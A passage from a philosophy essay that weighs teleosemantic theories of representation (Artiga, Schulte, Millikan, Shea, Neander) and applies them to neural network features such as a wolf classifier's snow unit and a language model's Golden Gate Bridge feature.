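Artiga replies that the third premise holds only when the two explanations are independent. God's wishes would be separate from the weather. But when a chemist explains a burst pipe by how H₂O molecules arrange themselves as they freeze, that does not show that water was irrelevant, because water is H₂O. Teleosemantics similarly holds that for a state to be a representation is for it to have a place among mechanisms with certain functions, so an explanation that cites those functions does not compete with one that cites representation. Relying on the third premise therefore assumes that teleosemantics is false, which is what the argument was meant to help show.

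Artiga's argument is stronger than his critics'. His other reply, that the concept of representation has to help with explanation in general but not in every case, is reasonable but less useful, because the critics' complaint covers a very large class of cases. If calling a state a representation never helped explain any of them, that would be a good reason to draw the boundary elsewhere.

### Schulte's challenge

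Schulte (2019), in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, answered that the real explanatory challenge to the liberal view is to say what content adds to a purely "syntactic" account, which mentions only the chain of causes from stimulus to behaviour. He argued that the exclusion argument is not this challenge, and that nothing Artiga had said met it.

The syntactic account is harder to answer because it leaves out functions. On Millikan's theory, a state is a representation partly because of a history of selection. The causal chain from the magnetic field to the magnetosome to the direction of swimming includes none of that history. So we cannot reply that the syntactic account describes representation in other words, as we could when the rival account cited functions. Schulte's point succeeds against Artiga's 2016 paper.

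Artiga responds to the challenge in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* with the example of crickets and bats. Bats hunt by ultrasound, which moves the eardrums on a cricket's front legs. Receptors there respond to the high frequencies and excite a neuron called AN2, and when AN2 fires strongly enough, the cricket steers away. This chain explains why the cricket turned when it did, but not why AN2 is connected to steering at all. Fred Dretske called the explanation of such a connection a structuring cause, as distinct from the triggering cause that sets off a response on a particular occasion. In the cricket, the structuring cause is that AN2's firing coincided with the presence of bats often enough for selection to favour the connection. Explaining why turning away tends to save the cricket's life also requires mentioning the bat.

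Selection also explains why crickets have strong legs, which are not representations. But we cannot explain why AN2's firing was useful without mentioning its correspondence to bats, so content has some explanatory role even in a cricket.

Artiga's argument from pheromone traps is weaker. These traps release the scent of a female moth, and males fly into them and die. Artiga says that no purely causal account can explain this, because an absent female explains the males' behaviour. But the scent is present, and it explains the flight by acting on the moth's antennae, which act on its brain and wings. The causal account doesn't explain why males respond to this scent or in what sense the moth has made a mistake. So Schulte seems right about individual movements, and Artiga seems right about why moths are wired to make them and what counts as success or failure.

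Artiga adds that attributing content to detectors suggests useful research. Researchers who asked which pattern of firing in AN2 carried the information found that bursts of spikes, but not isolated spikes, reliably predicted the cricket's turns. But they could have reached the same result by asking which pattern causes the turn, so the example adds little to Artiga's case.

### Matrix multiplication and brains

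The exclusion argument applies to neural networks with unusual clarity. As Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, explains, an ordinary network applies one transformation after another to its input. With three layers, and leaving out the added constants, its output is

f(x) = g(W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁x))),

where x is the list of input numbers, each W is a table of weights, and g is the simple rule that each neuron applies to its sum. Anyone with the weights and enough patience can calculate every output. If a complete explanation of this kind leaves no room for representation, then no feature of any network represents anything, however capable the network is. Duede, by contrast, thinks it trivial that networks contain representations in the functional sense that neuroscientists use. His doubts concern whether the individual parts of a network correspond to individual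 aspects of the world.

If the argument works for networks, it is hard to keep it from applying to brains. Suppose the chemistry and electrical activity of neurons explain every movement a person makes. Then the second premise is true of beliefs, and the third implies that beliefs are not representations either. Burge does not want that result. A critic could reply that a chemical explanation of a bacterium's behavior is short and misses little, while one of a person's behavior would be hopelessly long and would miss what people have in common when they all take umbrellas because they expect rain. This reply is sensible, but it makes the argument depend on whether talk of representation captures something the lower-level explanation misses, rather than on whether that explanation is complete. By that standard, a language model with billions of weights is more like the person than the bacterium.

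Some philosophers accept a similar conclusion about brains. According to *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), Frances Egan argues that we can explain a cognitive capacity by the mathematical function the brain computes. On her view, talk of content is a helpful gloss that relates the theory to what its readers want to know. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* replies that in some areas of neuroscience, content is part of the explanation itself.

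Egan's argument seems to fit networks even better than brains, because engineers can read the function a network computes off its weights. But that function explains only why a given input led to a given output, not why the wolf classifier is usually right about the snowy photographs in its training set. Explaining that requires saying that its hidden unit correlates with snow and that snow correlates with wolves in the training set. Someone who agrees with Egan can answer that these are mere correlations. A teleosemanticist will reply that content consists in correlations that training has put to use, so the disagreement depends on whether teleosemantics is true.

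Dretske had a different reason for thinking that the content of innate detectors does not explain behaviour. He accepted that they represent, but he imagined that a recent freak of nature had made a moth's bat detector signal a mate instead. The moth would still flee, so what the state indicates seems to make no difference to its behaviour. Artiga replies that the same is true of a learned response until the animal has had time to relearn. Similarly, if snow began to appear with dogs, the wolf classifier would keep answering "wolf" until someone retrained it. Dretske's test would therefore count against the content of network features too, although he meant it to favour states that acquire their role through learning.

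### Hormones and saliva

A critic can drop the exclusion argument and still object that the criterion has absurd results. Schulte's example is vasopressin. The brain releases this hormone when the blood becomes too concentrated, and it makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Vasopressin has a producer and a consumer with the right functions, so by the criterion it seems to represent that the blood is too concentrated. Sterelny argued that by the same reasoning, saliva represents food to the digestive system.

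Artiga accepts that hormones count as representations, which seems fair. Biologists already describe them as chemical messengers, and "the blood is too concentrated" is a natural description of what the hormone signals to the kidneys. Saliva is harder to accept as a representation. Artiga suggests that we might exclude it by requiring representations to be arbitrary, meaning that some other state could have done the same job. Many different brain states could have linked red bellies to attacks in the stickleback, but saliva is useful for digestion because of its chemistry.

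Nearly every network feature would pass this test. If we swap two neurons in the same layer, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, the network computes exactly what it did before. Arbitrariness may therefore rescue the criterion from saliva, but it does nothing to narrow the class of features that represent. (Artiga's other suggestion, that a signal explains success differently from the thing it signals, is one of several restrictions that appeal to causes.)

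Papineau takes a middle position in *Is Representation Rife?*. He concludes that states simpler than beliefs and desires can have content, but only relative to a system, so the same state has different contents when we view it as part of different systems. This view may suit a feature that several parts of a network use for different purposes, but then there would be no single answer to what the feature represents.

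### Perceptual constancy

Burge proposes that representation begins with perceptual constancy. Buccella (2020), in *Perceptual constancy*, gives the traditional definition of constancy as the capacity to recover the properties of distant objects from ambiguous stimulation. For instance, a white cup looks white in both sunlight and shade, although it reflects much less light to the eye in the shade.

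Constancy might help settle what a state is about. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, start from the point that a response to one thing can equally well be a response to any of several others. If an animal's state follows a cup while the light reaching its eye keeps changing, we have a reason to say that the state is about the cup and not the light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte builds constancy into teleosemantics by requiring the producer of a sensory representation to have a constancy mechanism, and he holds that other representations can exist only where there are sensory ones.

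A simple example shows what this requirement would exclude. A camera has four pixels arranged in a ring. Each pixel normally reads 1, but a bright spot raises one reading to 3, and stronger lighting adds the same amount to all four. A one-layer classifier multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "spot" if the total is above a threshold. The total is the state that might represent the spot.

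No choice of weights will let this classifier reliably detect a spot in every position and under any level of lighting. Adding 5 to every pixel changes the total by 5 times the sum of the weights, so the weights must sum to zero for lighting to have no effect. But if four weights sum to zero, at least one of them is zero or negative. A spot on that pixel will not raise the total, so the classifier will miss it.

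We can now add a layer of four hidden units. Each takes the reading of its own pixel, subtracts the reading of the pixel before it in the ring, and replaces a negative result with zero. The readings (1, 3, 1, 1) then give (0, 2, 0, 0), which adds up to 2. The sum is still 2 if the spot moves to the last pixel, or if the light becomes stronger and the readings are (6, 8, 6, 6). When there is no spot, the sum is 0. A deep network that recognises cups in different positions and lighting solves a much harder version of the same problem.

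So the constancy requirement separates the two networks, as Burge and Schulte would want. Burge might still object that the four hidden units amount to a list, with one entry for each place the spot could be. That is a fair description of how this network handles position, but not of the subtraction, which works at brightness levels the network has never encountered. If Schulte wants a definition of constancy that doesn't already mention representation, it is hard to see what more he could ask for here.

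Language models are a harder case for Schulte. A model that receives only text has no senses in the ordinary meaning of the word, so if other representations depend on sensory ones, it has none, whatever its features do. Yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and these inputs vary at least as much as the stimulation a cup produces in different lights. Schulte would have to count reading tokens as a kind of sensing or explain why a feature that responds to the same subject across such varied inputs doesn't represent it.

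### Several cues and decoupling

Sterelny's requirement is looser. He compares piping plovers, shorebirds that lure predators away from their nests, with ants that carry their dead out of the colony. A plover can detect danger from many different sights, and it would still have performed its display if the predator had come from another direction. Danger therefore explains its behaviour better than any one sight does. The ant responds to a particular mixture of chemicals. When experimenters put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, worker ants carried 90 per cent of the pupae to the refuse pile. Sterelny concludes that the plover represents danger but that the ant doesn't represent death.

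Artiga replies that ants could have evolved to detect their dead by other cues, as some species have, and would still have removed them. If we consider those possibilities too, we can explain the ant's behaviour by the dead ant, just as we explain the plover's by danger. He admits that these possibilities are more remote than a predator approaching from another side, but argues that ruling them out would also exclude innate human representations. For example, there is evidence that five-month-old infants have an inborn sensitivity to the shape of a spider, and if we hold evolution fixed, only that shape will trigger it.

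This comparison is not very convincing, because an infant can presumably see the same shape at different distances and in different lights. The pattern on the retina then varies, which is the kind of variation Sterelny had in mind. Artiga's wider range of possibilities would also make the test far too easy for networks. If the training photographs had contained no snow, the wolf classifier might have learned to use ears, but that doesn't mean its actual snow unit responds to wolves by several cues.

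Even on Sterelny's stricter reading, a one-layer classifier can meet the criterion. Suppose it has three yes-or-no inputs, for pointed ears, a long muzzle and yellow eyes. Each has a weight of 1, and the classifier outputs "wolf" when the total is above 1.5. Any two cues are enough, so the total tracks wolves by several routes, although the network only adds its inputs and has no constancy mechanism. Shea's related requirement is also undemanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would exclude a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, but a plant that also closes them when the light changes would be just robust enough.

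A state is decoupled if it isn't tied to one cue or to one response. A belief can lead to many actions, whereas the stickleback's state leads only to an attack. Artiga asks why decoupling should matter to whether a state represents, rather than to how useful the representation is. He finds that critics who give a reason usually say that we can explain coupled states without mentioning content, which is the exclusion argument again.

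The one-layer classifier fails the decoupling test because its total has only one use. The final "cup" state of a deep image classifier also fails, because it can only make the answer "cup" more likely, however well the earlier layers adjusted for position and lighting. The bridge feature does much better, since it can contribute to many kinds of output. So a network can have excellent constancy and almost no decoupling, and a text-only model could have the reverse. Anyone who adopts one of these tests therefore needs a reason to prefer it to the other.

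### Ramsey's demand

Ramsey asks for an account of how a state actually serves as a representation within a system. He argues that it is not enough for the state to be reliably triggered by one thing and then cause another. Artiga explains that Ramsey accepts two kinds of state as representations: a model or map that the system uses to work things out, and an input or output of a process that solves part of a larger problem. An adding machine, for example, cannot handle numbers themselves, because numbers are abstract. It handles symbols, and we can understand it as adding only if those symbols stand for numbers.

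Artiga argues that detectors are states of the latter kind. To understand how a cricket avoids predators, he says, we have to suppose that its receptors represent ultrasound and that AN2 represents bats. But the cricket escapes from the bat whether or not we interpret its neurons, whereas without an interpretation the adding machine is only moving parts around and has no sum to get right. Artiga's argument is stronger for early vision, since Ramsey himself describes one stage of it as turning representations of shading into representations of shape.

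By Ramsey's standard, there is little reason to count the total in the one-layer classifier as a representation. The network classifies the pixels in a single step, so there is no smaller problem for the total to help solve. There is more reason to count the hidden activations in the ring network with a hidden layer, because they are the output of one stage and the input to the next. The first stage computes the contrast at each position, which removes the effect of the lighting, and the second adds up the contrasts to determine whether there is a spot anywhere.

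This standard is promising for larger networks too, though demanding in practice. Besides finding that a feature correlates with curves or cities, researchers would have to show which part of the task the feature helps with and how the next stage uses the result. A feature that merely responds to curves and raises the probability of "cup" would be one of the receptors that Ramsey rejects.

### The active consumer

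Patrick Butlin proposes that the missing condition is an active consumer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, an active consumer has one process for generating behaviour and a separate process for coordinating that behaviour with conditions in the environment. An ant that smells an alarm signal runs towards the source, but its ability to run does not depend on alarm signals. The signal only affects when and where it runs. The kidney's response to vasopressin lacks this separation, because the process that responds to the hormone is part of how the kidney reabsorbs more water.

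Butlin does not require constancy, so a simple sensor's output could be a representation if the right kind of system used it. This seems better than Schulte's version, which would exclude a smell that only one mixture of chemicals can produce, even if an animal combined it with memory to decide where to go.

The one-layer classifier has no active consumer. A single step produces the answer by comparing the total with the threshold, and the network has no other way to produce it. The deep image classifier has nearly the same problem, because its last layer turns the "cup" state directly into a probability for "cup", although hidden features in earlier layers may have more flexible consumers.

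A language model is a more plausible case. Claude can write a grammatical French sentence about cheese when the bridge feature is inactive, so writing French doesn't depend on that feature. When the feature is active, it affects what the sentence is about. This looks like the separation Butlin describes between generating and coordinating. But the separation would have to exist in the model's weights as well as in our description of its behaviour. If the same weights respond to the bridge feature and build the sentence, it is unclear whether there are two processes or one. Researchers could look for evidence by disabling the weights that respond to the feature and checking whether the model still writes good French about other things.

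Butlin's condition also implies that a very simple network could gain a representation without any change to its weights. Suppose an engineer connects the one-layer classifier to a robot that can already walk, so that the robot walks away whenever the total is above the threshold. The total now has an active consumer, because the robot's ability to walk doesn't depend on it. If the engineer designed the connection for this purpose, the total could become a representation. Burge would reject that result because the classifier still has no constancy mechanism, but someone who thinks content depends on use has less reason to object.

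## Content and error fixed by the nearest cause of success

Connecting a classifier to a walking robot gives the classifier's internal state a new use, and on a theory like Millikan's, a new use can bring new content. The content depends on what has to be true for the use to succeed. Papineau illustrates this with monkeys that climb trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake respectively, because each response would help a monkey survive if that predator were present.

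Success usually has many causes, though. A monkey that escapes a leopard also needed a nearby tree with branches strong enough to hold it. A theory that derives content from success has to pick out one of these causes. One way to do this is the success-side constraint, which requires the represented condition to figure in the most direct causal explanation of how the consumer succeeded. Millikan, Shea and Artiga each defend a version of this constraint, though none of them uses the name.

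"Direct" here means that few steps separate the condition from the success, not that the condition is close to the senses. The image of a leopard on a monkey's retina is very close to the monkey's brain, but the image isn't why climbing a tree helps the monkey.

### Picking out the cause

Millikan uses the least detailed Normal explanation of the consumer's success, which she also calls the most proximate one. This explanation leaves out background conditions and how the state came about. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, uses dragonflies to explain why it leaves out the state's origin. Dragonflies have neurons that fire only when a small target crosses the right part of the visual field. When the neurons fire, the dragonfly flies after the target, and it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. The pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye helps only by making the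 neurons fire. Once they have fired, the dragonfly's success depends on an insect being there.

According to Shea, a component of a system may correlate with many conditions, but it represents the one whose correlation with it explains how the system performs its task functions without relying on a further correlation. The dragonfly's neurons correlate with patterns of light, but this helps explain how the dragonfly feeds only because such patterns usually come from insects. The neurons' correlation with insects explains the feeding directly, so they represent insects.

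Artiga thinks that Millikan's version is right but incomplete, because it leaves too many candidates. It excludes the light, and so solves the "horizontal problem" of choosing a point along the causal chain. But the insect was also nutritious, small enough to catch and free of poison, and all of these properties helped. Artiga calls the choice among properties of the same thing the "vertical problem". His own "explanation-based teleosemantics" adds a step to solve it. We list the properties that the least detailed Normal explanation has to mention, and the content is the one that best explains why the others tend to occur together.

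Suppose dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, and the list of properties is "mosquito", "small", "nutritious" and "winged". The prey is small, nutritious and winged because it is a mosquito. Its small size doesn't explain any of the other properties, so the neurons represent a mosquito. The same procedure works for honeybees that collect water to cool the hive. The liquid flows, evaporates and cools because it is H₂O, so the bees' state represents water.

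### The frog and the black speck

Philosophers usually test these ideas on the frog, which snaps at flies and also at pellets that experimenters put in front of it. The main candidates for what its visual state represents are a fly, food, and a small, dark, moving thing.

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor doubts that natural selection can distinguish between such candidates. Selecting a mechanism for catching flies is different from selecting it for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if flies are the only such nuisances in the area. Yet the frogs would have had the same meals and the same number of offspring either way.

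Martínez makes a similar point with probability theory in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*. He imagines a creature that grabs orange, round things, most of which are peaches, and proves that its detector contributes the same amount to fitness whether we call it a peach detector or a detector of orange, round things. To see why, suppose the frog snaps at 90 flies, gaining 10 units of energy from each, and at 10 pellets, losing 1 unit on each. As a fly detector, its state has 90 hits and 10 false alarms, for a total of 900 − 10 = 890 units. As a speck detector, it has 100 hits, averaging 8.9 units each, and no false alarms, which again makes 890. The totals match because both descriptions cover the same 100 snaps and differ only in how they classify them.

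Millikan answered the argument for "black speck" in 2021 and returned to the frog in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024). As she reconstructs the argument, most black specks where frogs hunt are flies, so a frog that swallows a black speck has probably swallowed a fly. The black speck therefore seems to explain the frog's success. Millikan objects that this explanation is statistical, whereas teleosemantics requires a causal one. She also finds a smaller mistake in the argument, which is to infer that a frog's visual state was correct when it swallowed a pellet because the frog was not malfunctioning. A mechanism can work perfectly and still fail because the conditions it depends on are missing.

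We can test the causal reply by imagining changes to a single successful snap. If the fly had been white but the signal in the frog's optic nerve had been the same, the frog would still have got a meal. If the signal and the dark speck had been the same but the speck had been a pellet, it would not have. So, given the signal, the frog's success depended on the presence of the fly, not on its darkness. This would be true even if every dark speck in the history of frogs had been a fly, so the reply also works against Fodor, if we let causes settle what selection was for.

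But it doesn't remove every part of "small, dark, moving thing". A frog cannot swallow a duck, so its prey's smallness was one of the causes of its meals. Neander, who defends this kind of content, can also accept everything Millikan says about success, because her own requirement concerns what causes the state, not what causes success.

The causal test doesn't settle whether the content is "fly" or "food" either. A beetle would have fed the frog just as well, so "food" better fits Millikan's least detailed explanation. Artiga's procedure favours "fly" if frogs eat only flies, but if they eat many kinds of insect, no single kind explains the pattern. For dragonflies, which eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes, Artiga accepts that the content is something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and adds that "a bug" is close enough. This is a little disappointing from a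 theory meant to give definite contents, but the disjunction is much less harmful than "horse or cow on a dark night", because it doesn't count any mistakes as successes.

In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte proposes to settle such disputes by asking which contents fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, instead of consulting intuitions. Artiga also appeals to explanation, and argues that toads snap at bits of cardboard because they falsely represent a fly. But a simpler explanation is that they snap because the cardboard is small, dark and moving. This explanation is also more informative, because we can use it to predict which bits toads will snap at. The content "food" or "fly" better explains why toads have the reflex and what has gone wrong when one swallows cardboard.

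Bergman (2021) accepts that very simple representations have indeterminate content. If a frog's state is used only to trigger a snap, it seems reasonable to say that its content is indeterminate between "fly" and "food". A pellet is an error under either content, and the frog has no use for the difference between them.

### Bright pixels, snow or wolves

The snow unit in the wolf classifier raises the same problem. Suppose the unit responds to a large white area in the lower half of a photograph, and that all and only the snowy photographs in the training set have such an area. When active, the unit could represent the white area, the snow or a wolf.

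The success-side constraint rules out snow as the unit's content, although anyone who looked only at what activates the unit would probably choose it. The unit's consumer is the final step, which raises the probability of "wolf" from 0.5 to 0.95 when the unit is active. This lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.05 if the animal is a wolf and raises it to 3.00 if the animal is a dog. If we could remove the snow from a photograph of a wolf while keeping the unit's activation at 1, the loss would still be 0.05. Snow, like the darkness of the fly, brings about the state but contributes nothing to success once the state is there.

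So on Millikan's version, the unit represents a wolf. Shea's version gives the same result for a network this simple, because the unit's correlation with snow explains the correct answers only because snow correlates with wolves. On Artiga's version, the list of properties includes neither snow nor white pixels.

The gradients that training uses to adjust the unit give some support for this. At the final weight of 2.94, the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's activation is 0.95 × 2.94 ≈ 2.79 for a snowy dog, and −0.05 × 2.94 ≈ −0.15 for a snowy wolf. Training therefore pushes the activation down on each snowy dog nineteen times as hard as it pushes it up on each snowy wolf. There are nineteen times as many snowy wolves, so the pushes cancel, and a unit that responds to both animals in the same way stays as it is. If the unit's function were to represent snow, the pushes on snowy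 dogs would be strong pushes away from representing it correctly.

When the classifier mistakes a dog photographed on snow for a wolf, the location of the error depends on what the unit represents. If the unit represents snow, it is right about the photograph, and the error occurs in the final step, which treats snow as a sign of a wolf. If the unit represents a wolf, the unit itself misrepresents the photograph, and the final step works properly on bad information. Photographs taken on white sand also activate the unit, and they help to distinguish the candidate contents further.

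| Photograph | If the content is "white area" | If the content is "snow" | If the content is "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | True | True | True |
| Dog on snow | True | True | False |
| Wolf on white sand | True | False | True |
| Dog on white sand | True | False | False |

If the unit's content is "white area", it is not wrong in any of these cases, but if its content is "snow", it is wrong about a wolf on sand, even though it leads the classifier to the right answer.

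The argument for "wolf" faces a difficulty because the explanation of the weight is partly statistical. More confidence always lowers the loss on a photograph of a wolf, so the weight would have kept rising if training had included only the successes. It stops at 2.94 because 25 of the 500 snowy photographs show dogs. Perhaps the final step has the job of giving accurate probabilities, and the unit's content is "95 per cent of photographs like this show wolves". That content would be true even when the photograph shows a dog in snow.

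A defender of Millikan can reply that proportions matter to frogs too. If most specks were pellets, selection would have made frogs harder to trigger, but we needn't conclude that a frog represents the proportion of flies. The proportion explains how readily the frog responds, while a fly explains each meal. The reply is weaker for the classifier, because its output is a probability and its loss is lowest, on average, when that probability matches the true frequency. So "probably a wolf" remains a serious rival to "wolf", though both are about wolves rather than snow.

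Snow could become the content if the network used the unit in more ways. If engineers also trained it to answer questions about whether the ground is slippery, whether sledging is possible and why the picture is so bright, the unit would help with all of these answers because it responds to snow, and wolves would be irrelevant to them. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is more like this expanded snow unit than the original one. It can help a model to complete an address, describe a colour or translate a caption, and the common factor in these successes is that the passage is about the bridge. A state with one narrow use tends to get its content from that task, even when a person looking at its activations would describe it differently.

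### Success as a match with a label

A classifier succeeds in training if its answer matches the label someone attached to the photograph, whereas a fly nourishes a frog whatever anyone calls it. Changing the label on a photograph of a wolf changes the loss, but replacing the wolf with a dog doesn't if the label and the activation stay the same. The label is therefore the most direct cause of success, so the constraint, read strictly, gives the unit the content "someone labelled this 'wolf'".

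Artiga's horizontal problem arises again at the other end of the chain. Focusing on success rules out the white pixels, which come too early, but it doesn't decide between the wolf and the label. Martínez describes a related danger for theories that base content on benefits. What helps his imaginary creature must be a peach, but it must also be nutritious, unpoisoned and far from predators, and in the limit it must simply be good for the creature. We don't usually say that a frog represents "eating this will help me leave offspring", and a label occupies much the same place in training, since it is what the selecting process checks.

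This comparison favours "wolf", but not conclusively, since a label is a definite mark in a file and not just another word for success. Artiga's extra step can select the wolf only if the least detailed explanation mentions it, because the content must be one of the properties mentioned there. If that explanation goes back only as far as the label, the wolf can't be the content, even though the wolf explains why the annotator wrote "wolf" and the label doesn't explain the wolf.

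The content depends on which function we start from. If the network's task is to tell wolves from dogs, as its designers intended, the direct explanation of its success involves wolves. If its task is whatever training rewarded, the explanation involves labels. With careful annotators the difference hardly matters, and "wolf" is a fair description on either function. But if the annotators labeled every husky a wolf, a network that answers "wolf" for a husky is wrong by the designers' standard and right by the standard of training.

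For language models, the next token serves as the label, and the difference matters much more, as with the model that still answers "Warsaw" after Poland has moved its capital. Either way, the success-side constraint rules out snow and white pixels as contents for the original classifier, but it leaves open how far the content extends beyond the training signal.

### Wentworth and Petersen's challenge

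If the snow unit represents a wolf, a researcher who studies only its activations will probably mislabel it, because "snow" fits all 500 photographs that activate it and "wolf" fits only 475. A method that selects the label with the fewest exceptions will favour labels on which the unit is never wrong.

Wentworth and Petersen, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, raise this as a problem for interpretability research in general. They argue that most methods rely on correlation. A researcher might look for a pattern of activity that occurs if and only if an image involves horses. But a network can mistake a cow at night for a horse, so the pattern that actually means "horse" will fail this test. It will seem to mean both "horse" and "cow at night", when it means only "horse" and is sometimes wrong. Chalmers likewise observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial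 Intelligence* that a condition based on information corresponds to a common way of interpreting units and activation vectors.

They suggest looking at what training optimised a pattern to do, as well as what it does now. Wentworth is not sure this is the right approach, but thinks it at least addresses the problem. Several readers replied in the comments, some with good objections.

One commenter thinks that an activation is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose a person sees a cow at night and the "horse" neuron responds. If the person considers brown fur and black and white patches equally likely, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night". If the person confidently expects to see a horse when someone turns on a light, the neuron has led to an error, and we can say so without mentioning evolution. By this standard, the snow unit's response to the snowy dog is not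 a mistake. It leads to a forecast of 95 per cent, and a forecaster who gives a 95 per cent chance of rain is not mistaken because one such day in twenty is dry.

The prediction account is closer to the success-side constraint than the commenter suggests, because both define content by what would have to be true for the activation's results to be successful. It also assumes that predictions already have content. To expect a horse is to represent a horse, so the account must explain how the expectation comes to be about horses. In a trained network, the loss provides part of that explanation by comparing each output with a label or token. The prediction account therefore works best for a network's outputs, and needs something like a theory of consumers to cover its internal activations.

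Another commenter asks how a detector can be wrong by the standard of its own history. If none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, then selection never acted against responding to one. Past successes explain the response to this cow as much as they explain the response to any new horse. The objection applies to dogs on white sand, which were not in the training set, but not to snowy dogs, because the training set included 25 of them and training penalized the classifier's response each time.

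According to teleosemantics, content depends on what explained the successes, so an error need not resemble anything that was selected against. Wolves explained the snow unit's successes, so its response to a dog on sand is an error, even if it is the first one. One objection is that "wolf, or dog on white sand" fits the same history. Artiga, following Sterelny, answers a similar objection by saying that such artificial combinations are a general problem in philosophy, not one specific to theories of content. That seems fair, because a biologist can say that dragonflies evolved to catch mosquitoes without first ruling out "mosquitoes or flying pigs".

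The commenter prefers to define malfunction by future selection. If a friend points out the cow's horns, and the horse detector then stops responding to cows, the earlier response was a malfunction. This definition works badly for networks. Once developers finish training a model and fix its weights, there is no future selection, so nothing inside it could be wrong. If they might train it again, whether today's activation is an error would depend on what they decide next month.

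Some apparent errors have other explanations. A third commenter notes that if a sparse autoencoder's latent for cats also responds to raccoons, the fault may lie in the autoencoder rather than the network. Alternatively, the network's cat detector might also respond to raccoons, with later layers correcting it. Selection acts on the whole network. Another reader adds that a network could recognise objects perfectly using components that respond to things like "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them in the right arrangement.

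The success-side constraint can accommodate this. Suppose unit A is active for cats and raccoons, unit B is active for raccoons only, and a later unit subtracts B from A to detect cats. B cancels A's response to a raccoon, but nothing would cancel A's response to a dog, so that response would produce a wrong answer. When A is active, the later unit succeeds only if there is a cat or a raccoon, so that is A's content, and A's response to a raccoon is correct. We could not know this from A's activations or the network's final answers without finding out how the later unit uses A.

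Calling a response an error can help to predict what further training will do to a network. It doesn't help to predict a finished model's behaviour, since a detector that responds to cows at night has the same effects whether or not we call the response an error. One could therefore object that the label is irrelevant to interpretability, which is about what a network does. But suppose engineers add a unit that reliably tells wolves from dogs to a network that has been relying on a snow unit, and then resume training. The weight on the snow unit will start to fall. We would expect this if the snow unit represents wolves, because the network now has a better source of the same information, but not if it represents snow, which it still detects as well as it ever did.

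### Unfamiliar inputs and artificial activations

A representation can be false because a Normal condition is missing. In the classifier's training set, snow usually went with wolves, which is why a unit that responded to snow could perform its function. At a ski resort full of dogs, the unit's mechanism works the same way, but snow no longer goes with wolves. The unit still represents a wolf, and it is usually wrong. A state can therefore have content even when the input is unfamiliar, so long as the state is of a kind that training used.

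It is harder to say what an activation represents when an experimenter sets it directly. Suppose someone shows the classifier a dog on grass and forces the snow unit to 1. It is reasonable to say that the forced activation falsely represents a wolf, because an activation of 1 is a kind of state that the final step used on hundreds of photographs. The state does not inherit a function from its producer, which did not make it in anything like the usual way, but its established use can still give it content. Similarly, if an enemy agent had hung one lantern in the church tower, Paul Revere would have received a false message rather than a meaningless one, because the signal already had a use, whoever lit it.

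That reasoning does not extend to states that never occurred in training. If the experimenter sets the unit to 10, the classifier gives odds of more than six trillion to one in favour of "wolf". No training photograph produced an activation of 10, and nothing in the history of the final step determines what that activation should correspond to. A new state could get content only from the mechanism that normally produces the unit's activations, and here the experimenter bypassed that mechanism.

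When Templeton and colleagues forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, they pushed it far outside its usual range. Claude then described itself as the bridge, which shows how later layers respond to an extreme value. It would go too far to call that value a false representation that Claude is the bridge, or even a very confident representation of the bridge. Experiments that keep a feature within its usual range are better evidence about its content.

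### A limit on content, not on status

None of this makes Millikan's criterion much harder to meet. A magnetosome and the arms of a Watt governor still count as representations, although the constraint makes the magnetosome represent the direction of oxygen-poor water instead of magnetic north. The unit for date stamps fails because nothing about the stamps explains any success, but Millikan's requirement of a correspondence that the consumer needs already excluded it.

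The success-side constraint therefore helps determine what a state represents, but not whether it is a representation. It would exclude more if we required every representation to have exactly one most direct cause of success. The frog's state might then fail, because "fly" and "food" are so hard to separate, and so might the snow unit, because we would have to choose between wolves and labels. But Artiga allows disjunctive contents and Bergman accepts indeterminate ones, and it would be odd to deny that a frog represents its prey because we can't decide whether to describe that prey as a fly or as food.

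## Requiring that the represented thing cause the state

On the success-side constraint, the wolf classifier's snow unit represents a wolf, yet the wolf has no effect on the unit. If we painted the animal out of a photograph and left the snow, the unit would be just as active. Philosophers who accept an input-side constraint hold that a state can represent a condition only if the condition causes the state or the state carries information about the condition. They would reject this result, or at least want to know more before accepting it.

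### Indicating, responding and correlating

On Dretske's version, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In 1981 Dretske held that a state carries information about a condition only if, given the background conditions, it makes that condition certain. In the classifier's training set, activity in the snow unit makes it certain that the photograph contains snow, but leaves a 5 per cent chance that the animal is a dog rather than a wolf. By this strict standard, the unit can have the function of indicating snow but not a wolf.

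For Neander, the content of a perceptual state depends on what the perceptual system has the function of responding to. According to Martínez's review of Neander's *A Mark of the Mental*, the system must respond to things of the represented kind because they are of that kind. Millikan holds that functions are always effects, and Neander replies that some functions are functions of responding. For example, an animal that makes melatonin as the light fades will sleep at a better time than one that makes it at random times, so selection can favour making it in response to fading light.

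Martínez accepts that the gland has this function but doubts that the melatonin has a function of carrying information about the time of day, since its function may simply be to cause sleepiness. Martínez adds that Millikan already recognised functions of responding, such as the function of the chameleon's colour-matching mechanism. So Neander and Millikan agree about which functions exist but disagree about which determine content.

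In 2007 Shea proposed keeping Millikan's consumers and adding a requirement on inputs. A state in a simple system still represents the condition its consumer needs, but only if the state correlated with that condition while selection was shaping the system. Shea's reason was that scientists explain an animal's success by saying that it represented its surroundings correctly. If a representation is correct just when its success condition holds, this explanation amounts to little more than that the animal succeeded because it had what it needed to succeed. A correlation also explains why the animal tended to act at the right time.

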